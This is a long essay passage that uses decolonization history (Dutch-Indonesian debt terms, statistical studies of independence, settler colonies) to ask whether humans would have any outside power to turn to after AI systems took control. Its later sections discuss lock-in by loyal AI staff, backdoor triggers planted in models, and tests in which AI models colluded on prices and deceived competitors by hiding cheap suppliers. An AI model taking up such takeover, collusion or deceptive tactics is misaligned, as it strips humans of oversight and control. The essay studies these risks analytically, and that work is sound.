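Even a patron that helped a colony become independent had little reason to make the terms generous. At The Hague in August 1949, the Dutch demanded that Indonesia take over the colonial government's whole debt, including the cost of the two offensives against the republic. Mohammad Hatta, a former prisoner of the Dutch, led the republic's delegation. The American mediator, Merle Cochran, got the sum reduced. The table uses figures from Hoek and van der Kleij (2020), in *The Price of Independence*. Their total for the debt is slightly higher than the 4.3 billion guilders in other accounts.

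| | Billion guilders |
|---|---|
| Dutch demand | 6.5 |
| Reduction under pressure from Cochran | −2.0 |
| Debt that Indonesia took over | 4.5 |
| Unpaid when Indonesia stopped paying in 1956 | 0.65 |
| Implied repayment, 1950–1956 | 3.85 |
| Marshall aid to the Netherlands, for comparison | 3.5 |

On these figures, Indonesia repaid more than the Netherlands received from the Marshall Plan, but the result depends on the exchange rate. The aid was worth $1,127 million. At the rate after September 1949, 3.80 guilders to the dollar, that is 4.3 billion guilders, more than Indonesia repaid. But much of the aid arrived earlier, when a dollar was worth 2.65 guilders, which lowers the total to about 3.5 billion. Historians also dispute how much Indonesia repaid.

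A more basic problem is that repaying a loan differs from giving a gift. Indonesia got some use from the railways and harbours that colonial borrowing had paid for, but none from the war, whose costs its delegates had asked to exclude. In 1975, by contrast, the Netherlands cancelled about half a billion guilders of Suriname's debts and promised it at least 3.5 billion in aid.

Dutch companies in Indonesia also sent home 3.2 billion guilders in profits, dividends and pensions between 1950 and 1957. Indonesia had agreed to pay in full for any company it nationalized, and in 1951 it bought the Java Bank, its central bank, at 120 per cent of the market price. It also inherited the colonial government's legal liabilities. When a Dutch woman sued because a colonial soldier had murdered her Indonesian husband in 1948, the Dutch war ministry replied that the liability had passed to Indonesia. The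 ministry eventually paid her a settlement without admitting responsibility.

Tesser describes a political form of dependence. When great powers recognized new states, they often enabled local elites to partner with a "protective" power, which tended to preserve the existing social hierarchy or only modify it. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, she argues that rulers who need taxes and soldiers from their own people have to bargain with them, and over time the people win some control over the government. A foreign protector lets rulers skip much of this bargaining.

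Gabon became independent of France in 1960 and signed a defence agreement with it. In February 1964 Gabonese soldiers overthrew the president, Léon M'ba, who had been moving towards one-party rule. French paratroops put him back in office within two days. Iraq's independence in 1932 came with a treaty that let Britain keep two air bases. In 1941 British forces used them to help overthrow an Iraqi government that had turned to Germany.

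Indonesia had no Dutch garrison, so it could break its agreement more easily. It stopped paying the debt and seized Dutch companies. The Netherlands claimed 4.5 billion guilders for all its losses, then settled for 600 million in 1966. Indonesia made the last payment in 2003.

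## How much of decolonization outside forces explain

Foreign armies, lenders and patrons had visible roles in the independence of Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria, but most colonies became independent with less fighting. Thirty-three African colonies gained independence between 1957 and 1966, and few of them had to fight for it, according to the encyclopedia article *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*. Any estimate of how much of decolonization outside forces explain has to include these more peaceful cases.

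In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, the sociologist David Strang (1991) asked whether colonies across all the Western overseas empires tended to become independent at a certain age or at certain dates.

### Calendar date and the age of a colony

Some eighteenth-century French economists held that colonies, like fruit, drop from the tree when ripe. If they were right, a colony's chance of independence should grow as it ages. If the main causes lie outside the colonies, old and young colonies should tend to become independent at the same time.

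Strang measured the rate of independence, or hazard rate, which is the share of territories still dependent at the start of a period that become independent during it. A simple count would be misleading because the number of remaining colonies keeps shrinking. Ten departures in a decade would be 5% of an empire of two hundred colonies, but 83% of an empire of twelve.

The table shows the method with invented figures for sixty colonies.

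| Period | Colonies conquered in 1860 | Rate | Colonies conquered in 1900 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1939 | 4 of 40 leave | 10% | 2 of 20 leave | 10% |
| 1940–1959 | 12 of 36 leave | 33% | 6 of 18 leave | 33% |
| 1960–1979 | 18 of 24 leave | 75% | 9 of 12 leave | 75% |

In this example, the rate at which colonies leave rises steeply over time, but in any one period it is the same for older and younger colonies. The older colonies turned sixty in 1920, and 10 per cent of them left in the next twenty years. The younger ones turned sixty in 1960, and 75 per cent of them left within twenty years because the rate had risen by then.

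Strang found a similar pattern in real colonies, where the rate of decolonization varied greatly with the date but hardly at all with a colony's age. For example, the Portuguese founded Luanda, the capital of Angola, in the 1570s, and Britain took over Kenya in 1895, yet Kenya became independent only twelve years before Angola. Strang inferred that the main causes of decolonization lay outside the colonies.

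But a colony's age is a crude measure of what was happening inside it. Schools, newspapers and trade unions spread through much of Africa in the same few decades, whether Europeans had arrived four centuries or forty years earlier. An internal change that reached many colonies at once would look like an effect of the date.

### Causes outside the colony but inside the ruling state

Strang attributes changes in the rate of decolonization to the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial ideas in international politics, and the spread of independence from one colony to another. Wimmer and Feinstein (2010), in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, also describe an earlier study in which Strang found that colonies of states with strong navies were less likely to become independent.

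Of these, only the dominant world power is plainly an outside power. In theory, such a state can trade profitably without ruling anyone, so it prefers open markets and welcomes the break-up of rival empires. Britain held this position for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States did after 1945. With so few examples, it is hard to separate the effect of American dominance from everything else that changed in 1945.

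The effect of anticolonial ideas is also hard to isolate. Strang treats the United Nations' December 1960 declaration against colonialism as a turning point. But seventeen African countries had already become independent that year, and many of them helped pass the declaration.

Strang also looks for causes inside the ruling states. In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), he argues that colonies became harder to justify as Europeans gained more political and social rights at home. Colonial politicians took up the same ideas. The ruling states did not want to make their subjects full citizens, but they also found it distasteful to crush movements that followed Western models. Strang's *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* (1992) adds that such states set up colonial legislatures, where local politicians could demand more autonomy.

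Strang's finding about dates is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of wars and patrons than it first seems, because the rate of independence could also jump if voters in Britain or France changed their minds about empire without any pressure from abroad. We also cannot always separate domestic from foreign causes. Portuguese officers overthrew their own government in 1974 because of African wars that Soviet weapons had helped to prolong.

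### Counting wars

Wimmer and Feinstein tested the effect of war directly. They followed 145 present-day countries from 1816 until each became a nation-state, by which they mean an independent state with a constitution that claims to rule in the name of a nation of equal citizens. Their list includes countries that were never colonies, such as Japan, so the results are only partly about empires. For each country and year, they estimated the chance p of the change with the equation

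ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds, a is a constant, and each x is a condition in the country or its empire. Each x has a coefficient b, and raising x by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(b).

| Condition | Coefficient b | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The country has a national organisation | 1.087 | 2.97 |
| One more neighbour became a nation-state in the past five years | 0.512 | 1.67 |
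| One more war in the country in the past year | 0.481 | 1.62 |
| One more war elsewhere in the empire in the past year | 0.297 | 1.35 |
| One more territory in the empire became a nation-state in the past five years | 0.124 | 1.13 |

The average chance in any one year was roughly 1 per cent, so a single war elsewhere in the empire would raise it to only about 1.3 per cent. Three wars at once would multiply the odds by about 2.4.

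Railways and literacy had no reliable effect, which supports Strang's view that colonies do not become independent simply by maturing. But political organisation inside the country had the largest effect in the table. Strang's comparison by age would have missed this, because people did not found national organisations at any fixed time after conquest.

The war figures may understate what outside powers did. The Second World War adds no more to the count than a small colonial campaign, and the main model uses the count from only one year back. Wimmer and Feinstein got similar results when they averaged over five years, but five years is still too short to capture some effects of a world war.

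However, the count includes wars that colonized people started themselves. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest that uprisings in Kenya and Malaya made Britain less willing to keep its empire, which hastened independence in Ghana, the former Gold Coast. If so, Ghanaians benefited from wars that drained Britain but that no rival power had started.

The effect of war was also weaker in the twentieth century. Before 1915, a war elsewhere in the empire multiplied the odds by 1.68. After 1914, it multiplied them by only 1.27, and a war in the territory itself no longer had a clear effect.

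Wimmer and Feinstein confirmed Strang's findings that independence spreads within empires and that powerful rulers keep their colonies longer. But they found no reliable effect of a dominant world power. Strang's evidence that independence also spreads worldwide disappeared when they left out the years after 1955.

Much of the rise after 1945 remains unexplained. Wimmer and Feinstein mention American power, economic growth that made more small states viable, and the declining popularity of colonialism in Britain and France, but say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The jump also came more than a decade after the war ended. Other things being equal, the odds in 1946–1955 were not clearly higher than in 1816–1820, but in 1956–1965 they were nearly twelve times as high.

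### Whether the Second World War was the turning point

Historians disagree about the reasons for this delay. Thomas grants that the war and the end of empire were closely linked in Asia, where Japan's conquests and then American dominance around the Pacific undermined European rule. He is more doubtful about the link elsewhere, partly because colonial control had begun to weaken before 1939.

The Depression of the early 1930s disrupted trade between the colonies and Europe, and from 1937 Communists organised strikes in Malaya's tin mines and at the Singapore naval dockyard. The ruling states were also changing their methods. France's left-wing Popular Front government planned welfare programmes for the colonies, and in 1938 Britain's Lord Hailey published a survey of Africa that encouraged spending on development. Thomas argues that the war interrupted these reforms rather than causing them.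 Jansen and Osterhammel start earlier, with the unrest that followed the First World War.

This is good evidence that colonial rule was changing before 1939, but not that it was about to end. Officials mostly wanted reform in order to keep the colonies. In December 1938 Malcolm MacDonald, the British colonial secretary, told Parliament that some colonies might need generations or even centuries to reach self-government, but most of Britain's African colonies were independent within thirty years.

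Thomas's stronger evidence comes from after the war. He points out that the French and Portuguese public supported empire more after 1945 than before. Many Africans also still hoped to gain equality within the empires. *Decolonizing Decolonization* (Cooper 2025) describes how Léopold Sédar Senghor, later Senegal's first president, wanted France's African territories to form a federation, which would then join France in a confederation of equals. Africans could then use their combined strength to make France share its wealth.

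African trade unions and veterans had a similar aim when they demanded the same wages and benefits as people in France. Meeting these demands would have been very expensive. Partly to escape them, the French government began handing powers to each territory separately in the mid-1950s. Senghor also hoped that Africans would have a voice in the new European Economic Community, but France's partners refused to take on the burden. African politicians then concentrated on their own territories, and by 1960 they and the French had, in Cooper's account, "backed into" a form of independence that neither had wanted until late in the decade.

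No foreign army or creditor forced France out of Senegal. Africans made the empire costly by demanding the equality France had promised them. Outside events still mattered, because the French government was anxious to avoid another war like the one in Algeria, in which Tunisia and Morocco were sheltering the rebels.

### Whether foreign powers created the demand for independence

Tesser argues that empires remained workable even after major wars, and that usually only a small number of people wanted a separate state. Others wanted land, equal pay or more local autonomy. Foreign governments often mistook their protests for nationalism, and great powers helped turn these varied demands into a demand for independence. Most accounts assume instead that colonized peoples wanted their own states and that war gave them a chance to gain independence.

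Rulers sometimes pushed their subjects toward independence by repressing them. In an interview with Lima (2025), *Rethinking the End of the Empire and the Birth of the Nation*, Tesser said that many Spanish Americans wanted home rule until Ferdinand VII returned to power and tried to crush them. Rulers' enemies also encouraged separatists, as when governments on both sides of the First World War supported national movements in enemy territory. Tesser thinks most of the German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires would have survived if they had won. The victors preferred to break up the losing empires into small states that they could influence more easily.

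Tesser argues that the British-led reconquest in Asia after 1945 did much to turn people towards separation. Most of Africa had no similar experience, and its politics were less militarized and less separatist. Senghor's plans fit this account well.

The Asian evidence is less convincing. Sukarno's party was already demanding Indonesian independence in 1927, and the Indian National Congress demanded complete independence for India in 1929. The reconquest probably won over many people who had not cared much about independence, but it did not create the demand for it.

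Tesser's definition of statehood also makes the great powers look more important. She treats statehood as the result of their recognition, so by definition no state could emerge without them. That is reasonable for a study of the international system, but it cannot show how much the great powers contributed to a ruler's decision to leave.

Her criticism of statistical studies is stronger. New states usually appear in clusters, so they are not fully independent cases, which is also the problem with the linked colonies in Lawrence's data. Wimmer and Feinstein account for similarity between successive years in the same country but only partly for links between countries, so their 145 countries might amount to only a handful of independent tests.

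### What would have happened without the wars

Outside shocks were not enough to end colonial rule, since the British and French empires grew after the First World War. Not every colony needed a shock of its own, either. Lawrence found that in the Second World War, nationalist outbursts in the French empire occurred only where foreign forces had come in, but by the end of 1960 most of the French colonies in Africa that had escaped occupation were independent too.

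An earlier shock elsewhere might still have been necessary. The Second World War hastened Indian independence, which deprived Britain of the Indian army and set an example for Africans. In Wimmer and Feinstein's model, five new states in an empire within five years multiply the remaining territories' odds of becoming states by about 1.9. But Britain gave up Jordan, India, Pakistan, Burma and Ceylon between 1946 and 1948, and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) did not follow until 1957. India's example alone was apparently not enough, and Ghanaians also needed their own parties and protests.

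Perhaps the wars mainly changed when colonies became independent. They did not change the date in the Philippines, because the United States had already set a timetable. India would probably have gained self-government within a few decades without the war, since by 1937 it had elected provincial governments and a mass party demanding more. MacDonald's talk of generations or centuries suggests that most of Africa would have waited much longer.

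A long enough delay could also have changed the outcome. According to Thomas, hundreds of thousands of people emigrated after the war from Britain and from Portugal to countries with imperial ties. Angola's white population grew from about 44,000 in 1940 to about 300,000 by the early 1970s. That was still about one person in twenty, but after another fifty years of Portuguese rule, the settlers might have been numerous and well armed enough to take power themselves.

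On this evidence, war and great-power rivalry seem to have largely determined when colonial rule ended in South-East Asia, hastened its end in India, and been one cause among several in Africa. Without them, many colonies would probably still have gained self-government, but later, and in some places only for the settlers.

### Countries where the settlers stayed

Veracini pointed out in *Settler colonialism and decolonisation* (2007) that research on decolonization has largely neglected settler colonialism. Results that do include settler colonies can be misleading. Strang found that these colonies became independent more readily than others, although Wimmer and Feinstein could not confirm this. But in the United States and Australia, independence went to the settlers, and the peoples they had conquered never regained control of the country.

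Independence for the settlers made matters worse for Native Americans. In 1763 Britain had forbidden colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. It enforced the ban poorly, but after independence the settlers had no distant government to restrain them. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave the United States the land as far as the Mississippi without consulting the Native nations who lived there, although many had fought on the British side.

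Some of these nations kept a patron for another thirty years. British officials in Canada supplied them with weapons, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh died fighting alongside British troops in the War of 1812. At the peace talks in 1814, Britain demanded a separate territory for its Native allies, but dropped the demand within months because it wanted to end the war. No great power replaced Britain as their patron. From 1830 the American government forced tens of thousands of Native people in the south-east to move beyond the Mississippi.

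Aboriginal Australians never had a patron of this kind. The Australian colonies formed a federation in 1901, whose constitution excluded Aboriginal people from population counts until 1967. Australia's highest court did not recognize their original title to land until 1992. Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders now make up less than 4 per cent of the population, and in 2023 Australian voters rejected a proposal to give them a body to advise parliament.

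In South Africa, too, some Africans lost rights as the settlers gained autonomy. African men in the Cape could vote on the same roll as whites if they met certain qualifications. The South African parliament ended this in 1936, five years after the Statute of Westminster freed it from British control.

Yet white rule in South Africa ended in 1994, and settlers also lost power in Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia. Population shares probably explain most of the difference from the United States and Australia. Europeans were about a tenth of Algeria's population and, in 1960, about a fifth of South Africa's. They also depended on African workers, who could strike. In the United States and Australia, disease, killing and immigration had reduced the conquered peoples to small minorities, and the settlers could run the economy without them. Bolivia, where Indigenous people remained a large part of the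 population, elected its first Indigenous president in 2005, 180 years after independence from Spain.

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, lies between these extremes. Its Indigenous people, the Kanaks, make up about two fifths of the population. In 2024 the French government proposed letting settlers who had lived there for ten years vote in local elections. Many Kanaks feared that this would leave them permanently outvoted, and at least fourteen people died in the riots that followed.

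International rules also make it harder for conquered minorities to get outside support. In the early 1950s Belgium, tired of criticism over the Congo, argued that United Nations rules on colonies should also protect Indigenous peoples inside independent states. Many governments, especially in Latin America, objected. In 1960 the General Assembly decided that the rules applied mainly to territories geographically separate from the country that governed them. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization* notes that the distinction between overseas colonies and "internal colonies" is sometimes shaky.

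The Naga of north-eastern India came up against this distinction after 1947, when some of their leaders claimed independence on the principle India had used against Britain. India refused, and Cooper describes the cold reception they got abroad, even from newly independent states.

### Whether domination usually ends

By 2001, 139 of the 145 countries (96 per cent) in Wimmer and Feinstein's data had become nation-states. This figure is a poor guide to how often foreign domination ends, because they chose the countries from a map of 2001, so Australia counts as a success, while Tibet and Kurdistan are missing. They acknowledge this but reply that peoples seldom break away from nation-states, so the data omit few future cases of independence. South Sudan, which they also list as missing, became independent a year after they published.

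The reply is reasonable for a study of how nation-states form, but it is less reassuring about whether conquered peoples regain control. If peoples seldom break away from nation-states, then those living inside them against their will are cases of lasting domination.

The answer also depends on what we count. Nearly all the colonial subjects of 1938 lived in territories that later became independent, which is a hopeful result. The picture is less hopeful if we count each conquered people separately, since Australia alone had more than 250 languages when the British arrived, more than the number of colonies in the world in 1913. It is also not obvious how to score Nigeria's independence, because the country contains hundreds of peoples, many of whom still have little say in their government. Some conquered peoples, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829,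 did not survive long enough to be counted.

Colonial history therefore supports a narrower claim. In the twentieth century, domination usually ended where a distant state ruled people who remained the majority and whose work it needed. Domination has mostly lasted where settlers replaced most of the original population and governed the country themselves.

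## Would any outside power remain after AI systems took control?

Colonial rulers never controlled the whole world, and even in 1938 most people lived outside the colonies. Japan could invade the Dutch East Indies, the United States could refuse Britain a loan, and Tunisia could shelter Algerian fighters, because the Dutch, British and French governments did not control these countries. If AI systems took control everywhere, humans might have no outside power left to turn to, even if they had plenty to offer one.

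Three kinds of outside power might remain: states that had kept their own AI systems under human control, rivals whose goals differed from those of the AI systems that took power, and alliances between humans and AI systems that the new rulers did not control. Any of them would need computers, energy and weapons that the rulers could not seize or switch off, and would have to keep them long enough to affect the outcome.

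### A world without foreign enemies

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in detail that outside powers could disappear for good. They claim artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence, because they think roughly human-level AI would be enough.

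The paper covers an institution that people set up with AI systems sharing its goals, and leaves aside what would be stable after an AI takeover. But most of the reasons it gives apply whoever is in charge.

Foreign intervention is one obvious reason that past regimes ended. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, when it lost a war, and the Spaniards and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but it began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

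None of this could happen in a highly unified world. The three authors argue that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one, though they do not predict that it will happen. They consider its absence so far to be little evidence against its feasibility, because the technology to run one is recent.

It would be hard for AI systems that are not superintelligent to take control everywhere and leave no outside power. Governments are unlikely to give up power willingly, so the systems would have to overcome resistance in many countries with only a modest advantage. European states had a large military advantage over most of Asia and Africa for about a century and still did not come close to ruling the world.

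However, AI could spread in ways that armies could not. If ministries, banks and armed forces in many countries relied on the same few models, one flaw could appear in all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, and that humans could lose control of AI even if it does not surpass them in every domain. A takeover through shared models might reach dozens of countries quickly, but it would probably miss those that used other suppliers.

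### Supporters who do not defect

Many regimes fell to their own people. Finnveden and colleagues divide coups and revolutions into those that a regime's essential supporters started or allowed, and those that succeeded despite the supporters' resistance. If AI systems that shared the ruler's goals did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the ruler would no longer need to fear the first kind, and could defeat the second if strong enough.

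Colonial governments had to consider how their troops would react. Auchinleck did not dare punish the three Indian National Army officers for this reason. A commander with loyal AI-controlled weapons would not have had this constraint.

Loyal AI staff would also weaken pressure from abroad. Unlike colonial chiefs and policemen, AI officials that shared the ruler's goals would have no reason to hedge against its defeat. An outside power would therefore have to defeat or bargain with the ruler itself.

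Present systems could not replace all these people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Running a power station or a chip factory also requires people to do physical work. But a takeover would presumably involve later, better models.

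Finnveden and colleagues think even AI that is "substantially subhuman in some areas" might be enough for lasting stability. This is plausible for a human government, which could hire willing people to do whatever its AI systems did badly. AI systems that had just taken power from humans would have to fill the same gaps with the people they had disempowered. They would depend on collaborators, as colonial governments did, and those collaborators could hedge in case the AI systems lost control.

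The AI staff might not stay loyal either, since a system that keeps learning could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a ruler could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and settle hard questions by a majority vote among copies. These methods rely on easy copying rather than great intelligence, so rulers with only human-level intelligence could use them.

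Testing can't cover inputs that the testers are unable to produce. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular very large number. Whoever chose the factors would know them, and anyone shown them could check them by multiplying, but the testers could not work them out. An outside power that had planted such a trigger before the takeover would have agents inside the new government. The ruler's best defences would be to supervise its systems closely whenever such an input appeared, and to inspect their internal computations for hidden intentions.

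If AI systems escaped human control, it would probably be because their developers had failed to give them the intended goals. If these systems were no better than humans at solving that problem, they could not safely build more capable successors. They could stop improving if nobody else was improving, but even one serious rival would force them to choose between falling behind and building a successor that might turn against them.

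### From dominance to permanence

The last part of the argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, as many loyal AI systems as it wants, and the aim of staying in power. Such an institution could keep copies of everything it needed at many sites around the Earth, so no local disaster could destroy it. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power or escaping into space. The main exception Finnveden and colleagues allow is an alien civilization, which they do not expect anyone to meet for billions of years.

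If this is right, an outside power that disappeared would never come back. But dominance is a premise of the argument, so the argument does not show that AI systems could achieve it. The important question for humans after a takeover is therefore what happens before any ruler's dominance is complete.

The cost of surveillance gives some idea of how long that period might last. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one loyal AI system watches each person constantly. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour by their estimate. For eight billion people, the yearly bill would be

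8 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion

or roughly six times the world's annual output. They also report that the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Ten years of progress would therefore cut the bill to somewhere between $117 trillion, still about as much as the world produces, and $2.3 trillion, which is less than it spends on its armed forces.

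A ruler would probably need much less surveillance than this, since most people could not build a weapon of mass destruction. It could concentrate on laboratories, data centres and military bases. When the estimate was made, the world had enough chips for only a few million systems of this size, or about one for every few thousand people. The stock has since grown many times over, but AI rulers would also need chips for everything else they did. In their first years they might have a thin garrison, as colonial governments did, and struggle if they had to use it everywhere at once.

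### The country next door

An outside power can also weaken a regime just by being a better place to live. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in a chapter on whether a totalitarian government could last, excerpted in *What the Future Holds*. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to allow people fairly normal lives again after Mao. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts if it can control who succeeds its leaders. But as long as free countries exist, it must expose possible successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind its rivals.

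According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that people under a single totalitarian world government would have no other kind of regime to compare it with. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand or more, but admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

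Succession may matter less than Caplan suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging.

AI rulers would not age, but they would have successors whenever they trained or adopted a new model. A free country next door probably would not demoralize those successors. Soviet officials wanted to be rich and happy themselves, but an AI system with an unrelated goal might not care that humans elsewhere were happier. Its human subjects would care and might flee or protest, but they would not choose the next model.

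Caplan's other point applies more directly. A regime that competes with other countries has to keep changing, and something could go wrong each time.

### States that kept control of their AI

A state could serve as an outside power only if the takeover stopped at its border. This would most likely happen if AI systems took control in one leading country while the other leading country used different systems. The United States and China are now close enough in AI for this to be a realistic possibility.

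In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cited a Mozilla report that put China's open models about four months behind the American frontier.

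The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. Chinese companies face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

A state nine months behind in AI could still be a formidable outside power. Tunisia mattered as an outside patron even though it was much weaker than France, and a state's nuclear weapons would still work against an enemy with better software. The lag would matter most if AI systems could use it to break into the state's networks before anyone there understood what had happened.

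Whether China could remain an outside power also depends on how much its AI differs from American AI. A Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs might share some of that model's faults, including the ones that led to the takeover. China would also need chips and data centres that nobody abroad could disable. The American controls that slow Chinese AI may, as a side effect, make China more suitable as an outside power, since they encourage it to make its own chips and rely less on American models.

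A surviving state would then have to stay under human control, which might be harder than surviving the takeover. Its generals would face an enemy that made decisions in seconds, so they would be tempted to let their own AI systems act without human approval. If a series of reasonable military decisions gave those systems too much authority, humans would lose control there as well.

Even a strong state that kept control might decide not to intervene, as the United States did over Hungary in 1956. It could also intervene, win and keep what it had won. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in, describes how a great-power war could leave a single state able to impose a lasting world order by force. People freed from AI rulers might prefer to live under such a state, but they would again have no outside power to turn to.

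### Rival AI systems

Several companies now have models of similar ability. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a broad index of capabilities, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order varied by task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a robotics test (79 to 75), but Fable 5.2 did better on factual knowledge and hard physics problems.

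The previous generation was similarly close. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall on Epoch's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

If humans lost control while the leading models were this close, no system would begin with an overwhelming lead. This makes rivalry between AI systems more likely, and it is the best current evidence against a single AI ruler. But these tests measure what models can do when people ask them, and they provide little evidence about the goals models would pursue if people could no longer stop them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic might have similar goals even though the companies compete, because companies train their models in similar ways on similar data.

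Copies of a single model could also come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about digital copies of human brains, which would have opposed interests despite their identical characters if each copy cared about its own happiness. AI systems could be in the same position if each had the goal of keeping itself running.

Researchers have tested whether AI systems tend to collude or compete, mostly in markets and simple games. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war.

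Language models behave less uniformly. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's readily forgave betrayal. These models are now long out of date, so the differences between companies may have changed.

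In a test that the company Andon Labs published in early 2026, several AI models ran competing vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, but it also sent them to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Britain and France similarly colluded and competed with each other in the Middle East during the First World War.

These systems were playing for small stakes and mostly trying to do what their users had asked, so the results are weak evidence about a takeover. The results do suggest that AI systems can collude without sharing a goal, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other and can punish betrayal. This makes it risky to count on rivalry to prevent a takeover. Systems with different goals would all benefit from escaping human control, because humans could shut any of them down. Once they had escaped, they would no longer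 share that interest and might start to compete.

### Why rivalry might not last

Rivalry that exists before a takeover could also end during it or soon afterwards, most simply if one side wins. In the early eighteenth century, Native nations around the Great Lakes could bargain with both France and Britain, and each gave them presents to keep them from siding with the other. After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, it no longer had a competitor there, so its commander cut the presents even though the Native nations had not suddenly become weaker.

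Rivals can also agree to share what they take. Between the early 1880s and 1914, the European colonial powers took almost all of Africa without going to war with one another over it. They agreed on borders at conferences and in treaties, and Africans had few chances to play one power against another.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could make such agreements much harder to break. Parties with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This would solve what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but fight because one cannot trust the other to keep it.

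For example, suppose that two AI systems, A and B, are competing for resources worth 100, and that a war would cost each of them 10. Each now has an even chance of winning, so each can expect this much from fighting:

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

An even split would give them 50 each, so both should prefer it. But suppose A is growing faster and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning in two years. A could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, and would demand at least that much for peace, leaving B with 20 at most. If B has only A's promise to rely on, it does better to attack now, which gives it an expected 40.

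A jointly built enforcer would stop A from going back on the even split, so B would have no reason to attack. A should accept this too, because 50 is better than the 40 it could expect if B attacked at once. Either might have wanted human help while preparing for war, but neither would need it after the settlement. The terms might still protect humans if A or B cared about them.

The plan does not require superintelligence, but both sides would have to be sure that the enforcer had the agreed goals and that the other side had not hidden a preference in it. People cannot yet reliably check this even in models they build themselves. AI systems of roughly human ability might do better by having thousands of copies inspect the enforcer, though each side would also have thousands of copies looking for ways to cheat. Finnveden and colleagues call the idea speculative. Cruder deals, like the partition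 of Africa, seem more likely to come first, and they would leave humans some hope that the parties would come into conflict.

New inventions could also keep a rivalry going by helping the weaker side. Finnveden and colleagues think this matters only while the competitors are fairly equal, because a dominant power could withstand almost any surprise. They also expect AI to speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts of power. A contest that would have taken empires forty years might then end in one or two years, before humans had worked out whom to support.

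A ruler that came out ahead could become secure in stages, making itself safe for a few decades and using that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. The table compares two imaginary rulers that each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their dominance in the first thirty years. One faces the same risk in every later thirty-year period, while the other halves its risk each time.

| Years since the takeover | Chance of still being dominant, constant risk | Chance of still being dominant, risk halves each period |
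|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 80% |
| 90 | 51% | 68% |
| 150 | 33% | 66% |
| 300 | 11% | 65% |

The second ruler's chance of staying in power never falls below about 65 per cent, and more than half of its total risk of losing power comes in the first thirty years. For colonial rulers the risk grew later, as the rate of independence rose steeply in the twentieth century, so colonized peoples could fail for generations and still have their best chance ahead of them. If AI rulers became more secure over time, humans would have their best chance of regaining control near the beginning.

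### Humans and AI systems on the same side

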